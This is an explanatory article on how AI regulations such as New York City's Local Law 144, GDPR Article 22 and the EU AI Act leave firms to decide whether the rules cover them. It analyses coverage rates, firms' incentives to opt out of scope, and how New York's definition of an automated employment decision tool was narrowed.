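# Self-assessed applicability in AI regulation

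## What does it mean for a firm to decide whether a rule applies to it?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) leave firms to decide, at least at first, whether the laws apply to them. One example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It bars employers from screening job applicants with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year.

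Suppose a bank and a retailer buy the same program to rank job applicants by their résumés. At the bank, the ranking counts for 40 per cent of the decision to invite someone to interview, and a work sample and a reference count for 30 per cent each. At the retailer, the three count equally. The city's rule covers a tool whose output weighs more than any other criterion, so it covers the bank's use of the program. It doesn't cover the retailer's, provided its recruiters never rely on the ranking alone or let it overrule their own conclusions. The bank has to arrange an audit, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The retailer has none of these duties and need not tell anyone how it weighs the ranking, so someone who applies to both firms can't know that the law protects them at only one. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to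 the law, points out that a model's legal status depends on how much influence a firm gives it, which is "an entirely organizational matter".

Self-assessed applicability is an arrangement of this kind, in which the regulated party makes the first decision on whether a rule covers it. The legal conditions that settle the question are the rule's scope test. A firm that decides to treat itself or its system as not covered opts out of scope, and it may do so rightly or wrongly. (Some laws also let a job applicant opt out of automated screening, which is a different matter.)

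Three regimes supply most of the evidence on how this works for AI.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to fill jobs in the city. It requires a yearly bias audit, which compares how often the tool selects, or scores highly, people of each sex and each race or ethnicity. The employer judges whether a tool plays a large enough part in its decisions to count as an AEDT.

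Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful if the person reviewing the decision has the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, and uses them. The organisation that makes the decision judges whether its reviewers meet that standard.

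The EU's AI Act applies its main safety and documentation duties to high-risk systems, which belong to certain regulated products or serve a use listed in the Act's Annex III. The provider, meaning the body that develops a system or markets it under its own name, decides whether the system is high-risk. The Article 6(3) exemption lets the provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm. The duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

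### Applicability, certification and confession

Self-certification comes after self-assessed applicability. A firm that certifies itself accepts that the rule covers it and vouches for its own compliance. The AI Act contains both steps, which makes them easy to confuse. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a provider needs no official approval before it sells a system. It classifies the system's risk level, works out which obligations follow, and then determines whether it has met them, with outside assessment only in limited circumstances. The classification is self-assessed applicability, and the final check, which the Act calls conformity assessment, is self-certification. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which conformity assessment covers only the requirements for high-risk systems.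 A provider that has classified its system as something else therefore never reaches that step.

Self-reporting is also different from deciding whether a rule applies. A firm that self-reports tells the authority that it has broken a rule or that something has gone wrong, so it must already think the rule applies.

A firm that wrongly concludes that a law does not apply to it may leave nothing for an inspector to examine, whereas a false certificate is a document in the firm's name that an inspector can compare with the product.

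### Deciding first and deciding finally

The firm's decision is not final in any of the three regimes. New York City's lawyers can take an employer to court or to an administrative tribunal, which would have to decide whether the tool was an AEDT before finding a violation. Under the AI Act, a firm's decision can be reviewed by the market surveillance authority, the national office that polices products on sale. *Article 80*, as published by the European Commission, allows the authority to re-examine a provider's use of the Article 6(3) exemption and order the provider to comply. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to escape the requirements, the provider is fined. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

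But somebody has to start each of these reviews, and if nobody does, the firm's first decision stands. A market surveillance authority must have "sufficient reason" to think a classification wrong before it carries out an evaluation under Article 80. In New York, a complaint should include the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation, which is a lot to expect of an applicant who never received a notice. *Null Compliance* finds that the law has no formal mechanism for challenging an employer's view that it is out of scope. That is a little too strong, since the city can sue, but it is close to the truth in practice, because the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, has no power under it to look for violations, and the study's investigators knew of no complaint when they published.

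### Four kinds of scope test

How easily an outsider can question a firm's first decision depends largely on which fact the scope test turns on.

The New York test and Article 22 both depend on the tool's role in a decision made inside the firm. An applicant may notice a vendor's name on the application page, and a researcher may find out that the employer bought the software, but neither can see how much weight a recruiter gave the score. The employer may not know either. A personnel department can describe a ranking as one factor among several while its recruiters, short of time, open only the top twenty files.

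The main test for Annex III of the AI Act is a system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider has in mind, as shown in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. Outsiders can read much of this material, so the test is more open to scrutiny than the New York one, but the provider still writes the evidence. The European Commission's draft guidelines try to limit this problem. Under them, a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its advertising promotes those uses. A system marketed for almost any purpose also counts as intended for high-risk uses, unless the provider consistently excludes them. Even when the documents are clear, it can be unclear whether a use falls under Annex III. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of an AI agent that a company uses for on-the-job training. The Act lists certain uses in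 educational and vocational training institutions, but it is unclear whether a company's training programme counts as such an institution.

A numerical threshold replaces the description with a quantity, such as turnover, number of users or computing power. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Once the figure is known, there is much less to argue about. But usually the firm holds the figure, and outsiders have to rely on what it publishes or estimate it themselves.

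Under designation, an authority names the firms or systems that a rule covers, so a firm does not have to make the first decision about whether the rule applies to it. If the authority publishes the list, anyone can check who is on it. The AI Act lets the Commission designate general-purpose models in this way. The authority needs enough information to choose, and it has to actually make the choice. A firm it overlooks stays outside the rule until the authority looks again. Annex III of the Act resembles designation, but it lists uses rather than systems. The Commission can add a use to the annex, and each provider still decides whether its own product has that use.

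Laws combine these tests, and the combination can change what a firm must put on record. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes systems with a listed use as initially high-risk, with the possibility of "declassifying" them afterwards. This resembles a presumption of coverage, a rule that treats a firm or system as covered until it shows otherwise, but it is milder because the provider itself decides whether the system is exempt. Under *Article 6*, as it appeared on the European Commission's website in May 2026, a provider that relied on this exemption still had to document its assessment, register, and give the documents to an authority on request. The article imposed no such duty on a provider that had concluded, one step earlier, that its system had no listed use, even though that conclusion freed it from the same requirements.

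### Two errors and a rate

A firm that assesses itself can wrongly conclude that a rule does not cover it, or wrongly conclude that it does. The first error harms the people the rule should protect, while the second mostly burdens the firm, which pays for audits or paperwork it does not owe. The second error is a form of over-compliance, which also includes covered firms doing more than the rule requires. *Null Compliance* reports a possible case, in which an employer published a bias audit beneath a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT). Outsiders cannot tell whether the employer was right.

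The coverage rate measures the first error. Take all the firms that meet a rule's scope test and count how many of them are in practice inside it, because they treat themselves as covered or because an authority does:

coverage rate = covered firms treated as covered ÷ all firms that meet the scope test

Neither number includes firms that wrongly conclude the rule covers them. Coverage is also different from compliance. An employer that commissions a bias audit because it believes the law applies, but doesn't share the results, raises the coverage rate while breaking the law.

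The coverage rate is the share of employers covered by a law that treat themselves as covered. The number that treat themselves as covered is hard to count, and the number the law really covers is harder. *Null Compliance* reports a search of 391 employers' websites that found audit reports from 18, or about 5 per cent. That figure is not the coverage rate, because the law may not have covered all 391. Assume, generously, that it did cover all 18 and that no other employer treated itself as covered. If 20 of the 391 met the scope test, the coverage rate was 90 per cent. If 200 did, it was 9 per cent. No public source gives the number that met the test, because it depends on how each employer weighs its scores. The study calls this null compliance, a state of public knowledge in which missing evidence of compliance cannot count as non-compliance because nobody outside the firm knows whether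 the rule applies.

### Why regulators leave the first decision to firms

Firms also decide whether rules apply to them in other areas of law. A small trader, for example, works out whether its sales are high enough to require registration for value-added tax. *Null Compliance* criticizes New York's Local Law 144, but accepts that regulators commonly let firms determine whether and how a rule applies to them, under principles set by the agency, and that this law is within the usual range.

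Firms decide for themselves mostly because officials cannot classify every firm, let alone every use of every system. In a public comment included in DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the hospital group NYU Langone Health said that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posted positions in a single fiscal year and needed data analytics to process them. To classify that one employer properly, DCWP would have to learn what part the software played in each kind of hiring decision, and then do the same for employers across the city. European governments have had trouble with a smaller task. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites member states' delays in setting up their supervisory and conformity assessment arrangements as one reason for the changes.

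Firms also know things that officials do not, and the facts change. A deployer, the AI Act's term for a body that uses a system, can put a general-purpose product to a high-risk use, and the provider's obligations may then pass to the deployer. An official classification made when the product went on sale would have missed this. These are good reasons to let the firm make the first assessment, but they do not justify leaving that assessment unchecked.

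### Other explanations for low visible coverage

*Null Compliance* attributes much of the low figure of five per cent to the discretion that employers have. Its main recommendation is that a system's purpose should determine whether the law applies, regardless of how the employer says it uses the output. At least three factors other than discretion could also explain why there are so few reports.

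Weak enforcement is the most obvious explanation for noncompliance. An employer may know that the law covers it and do nothing, since the penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so the penalties can add up, but only if somebody complains and the city acts. If weak enforcement is the problem, more inspectors would do more good than a new definition.

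The city may also have meant to cover few employers. In December 2022 DCWP revised its proposed definition of an AEDT "to ensure greater focus", and its guidance leaves out tools that only search a résumé bank or invite people to apply. If so, most of the silent employers are silent because they have correctly concluded that the law does not apply to them. But the evidence from the rulemaking is mixed, since the final version widened the definition of machine learning and related techniques.

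Or employers may not use such tools much, at least for jobs in New York. One firm told the investigators that it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city. Surveys suggest that AI is widespread in recruitment, but *Null Compliance* found no reliable figure for the share of employers with any tool that might count as an AEDT.

The coverage rate helps distinguish between the possible reasons that reports are rare. If the scope is narrow or real use is low, few firms meet the test, and coverage could be high despite the small number of reports. If the cause is enforcement or self-assessment, many firms meet the test but few act on it. Enforcement and self-assessment are harder to separate because each affects the other. Frequent inspections would overturn many bad first decisions, and a scope test that depends on facts hidden inside the firm makes every inspection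 slower and more expensive.

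## Why would a covered firm treat itself as outside the rule?

Some firms misread the law. Others know or suspect that it covers them but act as if it doesn't because that is cheaper. A short calculation shows when it is cheaper and why a vague scope test makes weak enforcement worse.

### The price of coming forward

New York's law covers the bank whose résumé ranking counts for 40 per cent of the decision to interview someone. If the bank accepts that, it pays a compliance cost, C, for the auditor's fee, staff time and notices to applicants. It also takes on legal exposure, L. Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the figures and does not forbid a biased tool. But a published table in which one group does much worse than another could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case under other laws. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has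 offered a safe harbour to employers that publish.

If the bank treats itself as outside the rule, it pays nothing unless somebody checks and then finds the ranking in scope. Call the chance of a check p, the chance that the checker finds the bank in scope s, and the penalty F. The bank saves money by opting out of scope when

C + L > p × s × F

*Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Suppose, for illustration, that C + L is $40,000. That is about 7.3 per cent of the maximum penalty, so opting out is cheaper unless p × s exceeds 7.3 per cent. With a one-in-ten chance of a check and even odds that the checker would decide against the bank, p × s is 5 per cent and the expected penalty is $27,375. The bank therefore saves $12,625 on average by opting out.

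Few employers would expect to pay the maximum. If the bank expects to be fined for 30 days before it commissions an audit, F falls to $45,000, and compliance is cheaper only if p × s exceeds 89 per cent.

Some evidence suggests that L matters as much as the auditor's bill. *Null Compliance* cites a companion study in which several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to publish the audit. Those employers had already spent most of C, so if they were calculating at all, L alone must have outweighed the penalty they expected.

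### Silence and vagueness

A firm's chance of being checked depends partly on what it does. An employer that treats itself as outside the rule sends no notices, so it draws few of the complaints that New York relies on. It is also harder to catch than an employer that publishes a flawed audit, because it publishes nothing.

A vague scope test lowers s, the chance that a checker would find the bank in scope. If s is 90 per cent, complying is cheaper than opting out once the chance of a check is just above 8 per cent. That threshold rises to nearly 15 per cent if s is 50 per cent, and to 29 per cent if s is 25 per cent. If s is below 7.3 per cent, the bank does better to opt out even if it knows that an inspector is coming.

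The comparison is adapted from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model when people who have caused harm will report themselves. In the notation used here, a person reports if the fixed sanction for self-reporting is no greater than p × F, or p × s × F if examiners sometimes clear the guilty by mistake. If the authority sets the sanction exactly at this limit, everyone who commits the harmful act reports it, the deterrent is as strong as before, and the authority saves the cost of examining those who report.

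Kaplow and Shavell's scheme works because the authority sets the penalty for coming forward and can lower it until people do. A regulator that relies on self-assessed applicability lacks that control. New York can reduce C by simplifying its audit, but L depends on federal discrimination law and on who decides to sue. If the city can afford only a few checks, it cannot bring C + L down to match the low expected penalty for not complying.

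### Why the same vagueness makes some firms do too much

Vagueness helps a firm that wants to stay outside a rule, but it can also push firms to treat themselves as covered. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows how. The paper, written at the US Federal Trade Commission, gives the mathematics behind an argument the pair had published in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984).

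Let x measure how far a firm goes in some activity that benefits it and harms others. The harm is H, the chance that a court holds the firm liable is q, and both rise with x. A liable firm pays for the whole harm. Now take the socially best level of x, at which a little more activity would add as much harm as benefit, and ask whether the firm would gain by going slightly further. Its gain is

(1 − q) × H′ − q′ × H

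where H′ and q′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. The part before the minus sign is the familiar temptation: the firm might escape liability, so it expects to pay only a share of any extra harm. The part after it pulls the firm back, because each extra step raises the chance of having to pay for everything. If the result is positive, the firm goes too far. If it is negative, the firm is more careful than it should be, and Calfee and Craswell give an example in which this is likely even though courts err equally often in both directions.

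Whether firms over-comply or under-comply depends on the size of the penalty for a slight violation. When the penalty starts from zero at the legal line and grows with the excess, firms have no reason to leave a safety margin, and they only under-comply. New York's fines start at hundreds of dollars a day as soon as a tool counts as covered, so an employer near the line has a reason to move well clear of it, perhaps by cutting the ranking's weight to a fifth when a third would be enough.

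An employer may also publish an audit that the rule does not require. Suppose an employer is outside the rule but thinks that a checker would wrongly find it in scope one time in five. With a one-in-ten chance of a check and the maximum penalty, its expected loss from not publishing is $10,950. If its software vendor supplies most of an audit and the results look good, C + L might be less than that, which would make publishing cheaper. On this reasoning, published audits will come disproportionately from employers with good results, whether or not the law covers them.

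Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, go further and argue that uncertainty hurts the firm. It raises the chance that the regulator will disapprove of any given effort. It also raises the chance that the firm has done far more than the law requires, but the firm gains nothing from that. This would explain why large, well-advised corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. The argument fits a firm that intends to comply and wants to know how, but it fits less well when a clear test would plainly cover the firm, because a vague test lets the firm argue that it falls outside the rule.

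### What the calculation leaves out

The inequality describes a firm that makes decisions as a single unit, cares only about money, and knows the odds. Real firms differ in several ways, most of which make opting out less attractive than the inequality implies.

A bank may fear bad publicity more than the fine. Its lawyers and personnel managers, who often make the decision, may also think it their professional duty to follow the law however unlikely the bank is to be caught. And being caught is worse than F alone. An employer that the city catches must still commission the audit if it wants to keep using the tool, so opting out has only postponed C + L.

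Risk aversion can push a firm towards either owning up or staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a risk-averse person compares the certain cost of owning up with what he would pay to avoid the risk of a penalty, which is more than the expected penalty. A small employer might spend $40,000 to avoid a 5 per cent chance of a $547,500 fine that would ruin it. But L is also uncertain, so risk aversion will push an employer towards silence if it fears a class action more than a city fine.

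The calculation does not cover honest error, since a firm that has never heard of the rule, or is sure that it does not apply, has nothing to weigh. The inequality shows the direction of the incentive but cannot predict how many firms will follow it.

### Misreading, relabelling, redesign and ignorance

A firm can end up treating itself as outside a rule in at least four ways, which call for different responses.

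The bank might misread the test. It could think, for instance, that a ranking worth 40 per cent is out of scope because it counts for less than half, when the rule covers any ranking that counts for more than any other single criterion. Clearer guidance would fix this. But some misreadings are self-serving. *Complying with the spirit of the law* (Meers et al., 2023) found that some people admitted breaking the letter of Covid-19 lockdown rules but thought they had kept to the rules' purpose. An employer that considers its software fair could easily reason in the same way about a law against biased software.

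Relabelling changes how a firm describes a practice without changing the practice itself. The bank rewrites its hiring policy to say that the ranking, the work sample and the reference each count for a third, but its recruiters still read the list from the top. In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet calls the more skilful versions of this "creative compliance", which she defines as keeping to the letter of a law while defeating the policy behind it.

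One of her examples involves a scope test. British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if its parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. So a parent would take half the shares and appoint half the directors, leave the other half of each to its bank, and give its own directors two votes each. The parent controlled every decision, but the company was not legally its subsidiary, so the debts stayed out of the parent's accounts.

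Creative compliance also reduces the penalty. McBarnet observes that a tax scheme can fail in court without anyone calling it fraud, because the taxpayer had a legal argument rather than simply ignoring the law. A good legal opinion therefore lowers F as well as s in the inequality. Often nobody contests the argument, and it succeeds by default.

Her work complicates the case for clearer scope tests. A precise test raises s for a firm that is over the line, but it also shows every firm exactly what to avoid. McBarnet finds that creative compliance does particularly well under rigid definitions and thresholds, although regulators tend to blame uncertainty for avoidance. When Britain extended a payroll charge to bonuses paid in any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, financial firms began paying bonuses in fine wine.

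Redesign changes what a firm does. The bank trains its recruiters to weigh the three criteria equally and checks that they do, so it leaves the rule's scope in fact as well as on paper. The employer that told the *Null Compliance* investigators it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York made a similar change.

A firm that changes its practices to fall outside a rule may be doing what the legislator wanted. Article 22 of the GDPR is the clearest example. An organisation that gives a competent reviewer real power over its automated decisions falls outside the article by providing the human judgement that the article exists to protect. New York's law is a less clear case. *Null Compliance* interprets one of the law's aims as discouraging the use of biased tools, and an employer that stops using an unaudited tool serves that aim. But a biased ranking that counts for a third of the decision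 can still keep people from getting interviews, and no law requires employers to disclose the bias of the recruiters who replace a tool.

The coverage rate shows whether firms have redesigned their hiring or only relabelled it. Suppose 20 employers meet the scope test and 10 of them treat themselves as covered, a rate of 50 per cent. If 5 of the others redesign their hiring, only 15 still meet the test, and the rate rises to 67 per cent with no new audits. If those 5 only relabel, all 20 still meet the test and the rate stays at 50 per cent. The two cases look the same to an outsider who sees only audit reports.

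A firm can also deliberately avoid finding out whether the rule covers it. The bank never asks how its recruiters use the ranking, so it has no record that would place the tool in scope, and it never tests the ranking for bias, so it has no bad result to hand over in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* calls this deliberate ignorance and attributes it to the fact that discrimination claims can cost an employer far more than the city's fines. Guidance will not help, since the bank could easily find out and prefers not to. A duty to investigate and keep the results would change its behaviour.

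### French firms with 49 employees

Telling these behaviours apart usually requires information from inside the firm. In a rare case in France, economists could do it from official records.

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must organise the election of a works council and give it a budget, set up a health and safety committee, and share profits with its staff. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studies French tax records from 1995 to 2007, in which the number of firms drops sharply between 49 employees and 50. It finds that 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, against 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52. From the shape of the distribution, it calculates that the duties cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. It estimates that the French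 economy lost 3.4 per cent of GDP as a result, or 1.3 per cent if real wages could fall freely.

On this account the firms were redesigning themselves. They stayed small, or at least smaller than they would have been, to avoid the rules.

In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) studied the same firms using different records. Employers fill in their own headcount on the tax form, but they also report each worker individually to the social security system, where omissions bring heavy fines. When the economists recalculated each firm's headcount from the social security reports, the peak at 49 workers disappeared.

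Much of the bunching came from firms under-reporting their workforce. About half of firms below the threshold declared fewer workers than they had, which might be carelessness, but at 50 employees the share jumped to about 70 per cent. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50 employees, under-reporting by exactly two jumped among firms with 51, and so on, each error bringing the declared figure to 49. This pattern, which was still visible among firms more than 20 employees over the threshold, is hard to explain by accident. If the social security figures were merely noisy, over-reporting should have shown similar jumps, but it did not.

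Declaring a false headcount helped firms avoid the duties to set up a works council and share profits. Among firms with a single site, the share with a works council rose from about 25 per cent to 60 per cent as the declared headcount reached 50, but barely changed as the actual workforce reached 50. Profit-sharing followed the same pattern. The declared headcount should have had no legal bearing on either duty, because the labour code uses a different measure, based on full-time equivalents, which each employer calculates for itself and does not have to report.

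Both the chance of being caught (p) and the penalty (F) were low. The headcount on the tax form did not affect the tax bill, so inspectors had no reason to check it and a false figure brought no tax penalty. In most cases it was also the only headcount the public could see. In a shorter account of the research, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain that a trade union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on this figure. The union would therefore not look at a firm that reported 49 employees.

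Some firms also honestly misread the threshold, even though it was a single number. Firms that declared exactly 50 employees had works councils less often than those that declared 51, and the economists' further analysis suggests that some managers or staff wrongly believed the duties began at 51.

Researchers still disagree about how much firms really redesigned themselves to stay under the threshold. Garicano and colleagues knew that the jump was fainter in the social security data. They replied that their estimate depends mainly on the shortage of firms at every size above 50, which the peak at 49 does not determine, and that it is similar whichever records they use. Askenazy and colleagues object that such estimates assume that firms above the threshold obey the rules, even though more than half of those with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election.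 They also found that firms that under-reported later grew as fast as firms of similar size that did not, whereas firms holding back to stay under 50 should have grown more slowly.

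## How does New York's hiring law let an employer conclude it is not covered?

Whether Local Law 144 covers an employer depends mostly on how heavily the employer relies on its hiring software, but New York City collects no figure for this. By contrast, French officials held two headcounts for each firm, so economists could tell when a firm with 55 workers declared 49.

### What the law requires

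The law applies to employers and employment agencies that fill jobs based at an office in New York City, including jobs that require only part-time attendance and fully remote jobs attached to an office there. The city enacted it in late 2021 without the mayor's signature. It took effect in January 2023, six months before enforcement began.

The yearly bias audit must be carried out by an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the vendor. For each sex, each race or ethnicity and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool selects or scores above the median. A group's impact ratio is its rate divided by the highest group's rate. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 44 per cent of Black applicants and 52 per cent of white applicants, the highest rate, so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

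The employer must post the audit summary on its website before using the tool. It must also give applicants ten business days' notice, and the notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to request a different selection process. However, the city's rule does not require the employer to offer one.

The law sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, and so does a failure to notify a candidate. If that means one violation per applicant, an employer that ranks 1,000 city residents without notice could owe $500,000 at $500 each, nearly as much as the yearly maximum that *Null Compliance* calculated from daily fines. One practitioner interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), a study of the law's auditors, thought the law was ambiguous on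 this point. DCWP itself seemed to favor modest fines. In 2022 it proposed $375 for a first violation, in the same notice that proposed $1,500 for a restaurant's first violation of a ban on foie gras.

Enforcement may soon get tougher. The New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Since then, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has gained a commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools now.

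### How the wording narrowed

Under the statute, an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a score, classification or recommendation. A tool counts as an AEDT only if the employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council did not define "substantially", but it excluded tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people, such as calculators and junk-mail filters. A ranking that counts for a third of a hiring decision clearly supports the decision, so the exclusion does not apply, but it is debatable whether the ranking "substantially" assists the decision.

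DCWP settled the question by rule. Under the version it adopted in April 2023, a tool counts only if the employer uses its output in one of these ways:

- as the sole basis for the decision, with no other factors considered;
- as one of several criteria, with more weight than any other;
- to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

DCWP's first draft of the rule, in September 2022, covered a score that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. By December, DCWP had dropped "or modify". Suppose a recruiter reads an applicant's work sample and references, ranks her fifth, then sees the software's ranking and moves her up to third. The recruiter has used the ranking to modify a conclusion without overruling it, which the September wording arguably covered but the final wording does not. Almost any score that makes a difference modifies somebody's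 conclusion, so keeping "or modify" could have covered most of what "substantially assist" might mean.

People on both sides thought even the wider draft was narrow. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in its *Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) that DCWP's interpretation was narrower than the statutory definition. The law firm Proskauer wrote in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) that the definitions "narrow some of the more broadly worded language in the Law". The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the council had meant to cover tools that substantially assist human judgement, but that the proposed rules seemed to cover only tools that replace it entirely or predominantly.

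The final rule broadened the range of software covered. Both drafts required a technique that refined its inputs through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) removed that condition. A computer must still choose at least some of the inputs and their importance. If personnel staff set the points by hand, say ten for a degree and five for each year of experience, the law doesn't cover the program, even when the employer rejects people on the total alone. An ordinary regression can meet this condition because a computer sets the weights, so Groves and colleagues go too far in concluding that the definition is limited to deep learning.

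### Who asked for what

Groves and colleagues analysed 46 comments from the last round of consultation, in January 2023. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, including some of the study's authors, and seven from software developers. Others came from law firms, auditors and employment platforms. Vendors and platforms generally called the law too broad and onerous, and one platform wanted an internal team to replace the independent auditor. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" criterion, because employers could use it to declare themselves out of scope, while industry wanted it kept. DCWP probably could not have removed words that the council had enacted, so its choice was how to define them.

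Some requests to narrow the law's coverage also failed. One commenter on DCWP's rulemaking page asked it to drop "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the definition, but DCWP kept both. NYU Langone Health asked for an exemption for hospitals, arguing that waiting ten business days would delay urgent hiring. DCWP kept the waiting period, but its guidance removes most of the delay. An employer can post one general notice on its website and, ten business days later, start using the tool for any job, regardless of when it advertised that job.

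Interviewees who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The January comments cannot explain why DCWP deleted "or modify", because it had already done so in December. Comments on the first draft might explain the deletion, but DCWP attributed its changes only to "various issues raised in the comments". The evidence that lobbying narrowed the test therefore comes mainly from the interviews.

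They blamed much of the law's failure on a "last-minute addition" of the "substantially assist" language, but did not make clear whether it was added to the bill or to the rule. The phrase was in the act that the council passed, so DCWP's rule could have added only the definition.

### One ranking in three offices

A hotel chain uses the same résumé-ranking program as the bank and the retailer, and interviews the twenty highest-ranked applicants without reading anyone's file. The rule covers the hotel chain because it relies on the score alone. The rule also covers the bank, but not the retailer, because the retailer gives the ranking the same weight as each of its two other criteria.

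If the bank cut the ranking's weight to 34 per cent and gave the other two criteria 33 each, it would still need an audit, but if it weighted all three equally, it would not. The test is whether the ranking carries more weight than any other criterion, whatever its share. Two more employers, an insurer and a charity, show how odd the results can be.

| Employer | Weight of the ranking | Weight of the other criteria | Does the rule cover it? |
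|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | 100% | None | Yes |
| Bank | 40% | 30%, 30% | Yes |
| Retailer | One third | One third, one third | No, unless the ranking overrules |
| Insurer | 45% | 55% | No, unless the ranking overrules |
| Charity | 24% | 19%, 19%, 19%, 19% | Yes |

The charity needs an audit for a ranking with about half the influence of the insurer's.

DCWP's rule does not define a "criterion" either. The bank could merge its work sample and references into a single "recruiter assessment" worth 60 per cent. Every applicant's total would stay the same, but the software's ranking, worth 40 per cent, would no longer be the most heavily weighted item. Or the software could replace that ranking with a skills score and a "fit" score worth 20 per cent each. A tribunal might reject both arrangements, but the bank first decides for itself whether the law applies.

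A factor's weight on a form can also differ from its influence on the result. Suppose the retailer averages three marks, each out of 100. References nearly always score between 85 and 95 and work samples between 70 and 80, while the software's marks run from 20 to 95. Within those ranges, two applicants can differ by at most 20 points on references and work samples combined, so an applicant who leads by more than 20 points on the software's mark finishes ahead, even though the three marks have equal weight. The rule leaves open whether "weighted" refers to the weight on the form or the effect on the result.

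An employer can also wrongly conclude that it is not covered by looking only at the later stages of hiring. If the retailer receives 2,000 applications and its recruiters assess only the 200 that the program ranks highest, the score alone has eliminated 1,800 people. DCWP's guidance applies the law to screening at any point in the hiring process, so the law covers that first cut, whatever weights the retailer uses later. This partly addresses Data & Society's concern about a narrow definition, which arose because employers typically use such tools before the final decision.

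### Why outsiders cannot check the weights

An employer that concludes the law does not cover it does not have to record its reasons. If an employer does comply, its audit summary gives the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios, and its notice lists the characteristics the tool assesses. The employer does not have to disclose how much weight it gives the tool's score, so an applicant could read both documents without learning whether the score counted for a third of the decision or all of it.

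An investigator would need the scores, recruiters' ratings and outcomes for many applicants to estimate a ranking's influence, and only the employer, and perhaps its vendor, has that data. WilmerHale notes that DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, although it describes that power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law. The department would still need a reason to investigate a particular employer.

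Vendors know who their customers are, but DCWP's guidance relieves them of responsibility for the audit. Groves and colleagues attribute this mainly to the limits of the city's jurisdiction, because few vendors are based in New York, and also to employment law's focus on the employer's decisions. Even if vendors were responsible, they could not determine whether the law covers their customers, because that depends on each customer's procedure.

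The law binds only the employer, which also makes compliance harder for firms that accept that they are covered. The employer must have the tool audited, but the vendor often holds the data. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that vendor cooperation was "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance, and other auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements. Some vendors commission audits of their own products, but an employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data only if it has contributed its own. An employer that faces a dispute with its vendor therefore has another reason to decide that the tool's ranking carries no more weight than any other hiring criterion, and that the law does not apply.

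### What auditors heard from their clients

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners between July and December 2023, the first six months of enforcement. Most of the auditors liked the spirit of the law but did not think it worked well. Several said its scope was too open to interpretation, and the study quotes a complaint that the definition "creates huge loopholes". One described a "first hurdle" at which clients asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. According to the study, auditors also negotiated with lawyers over whether a system was in scope.

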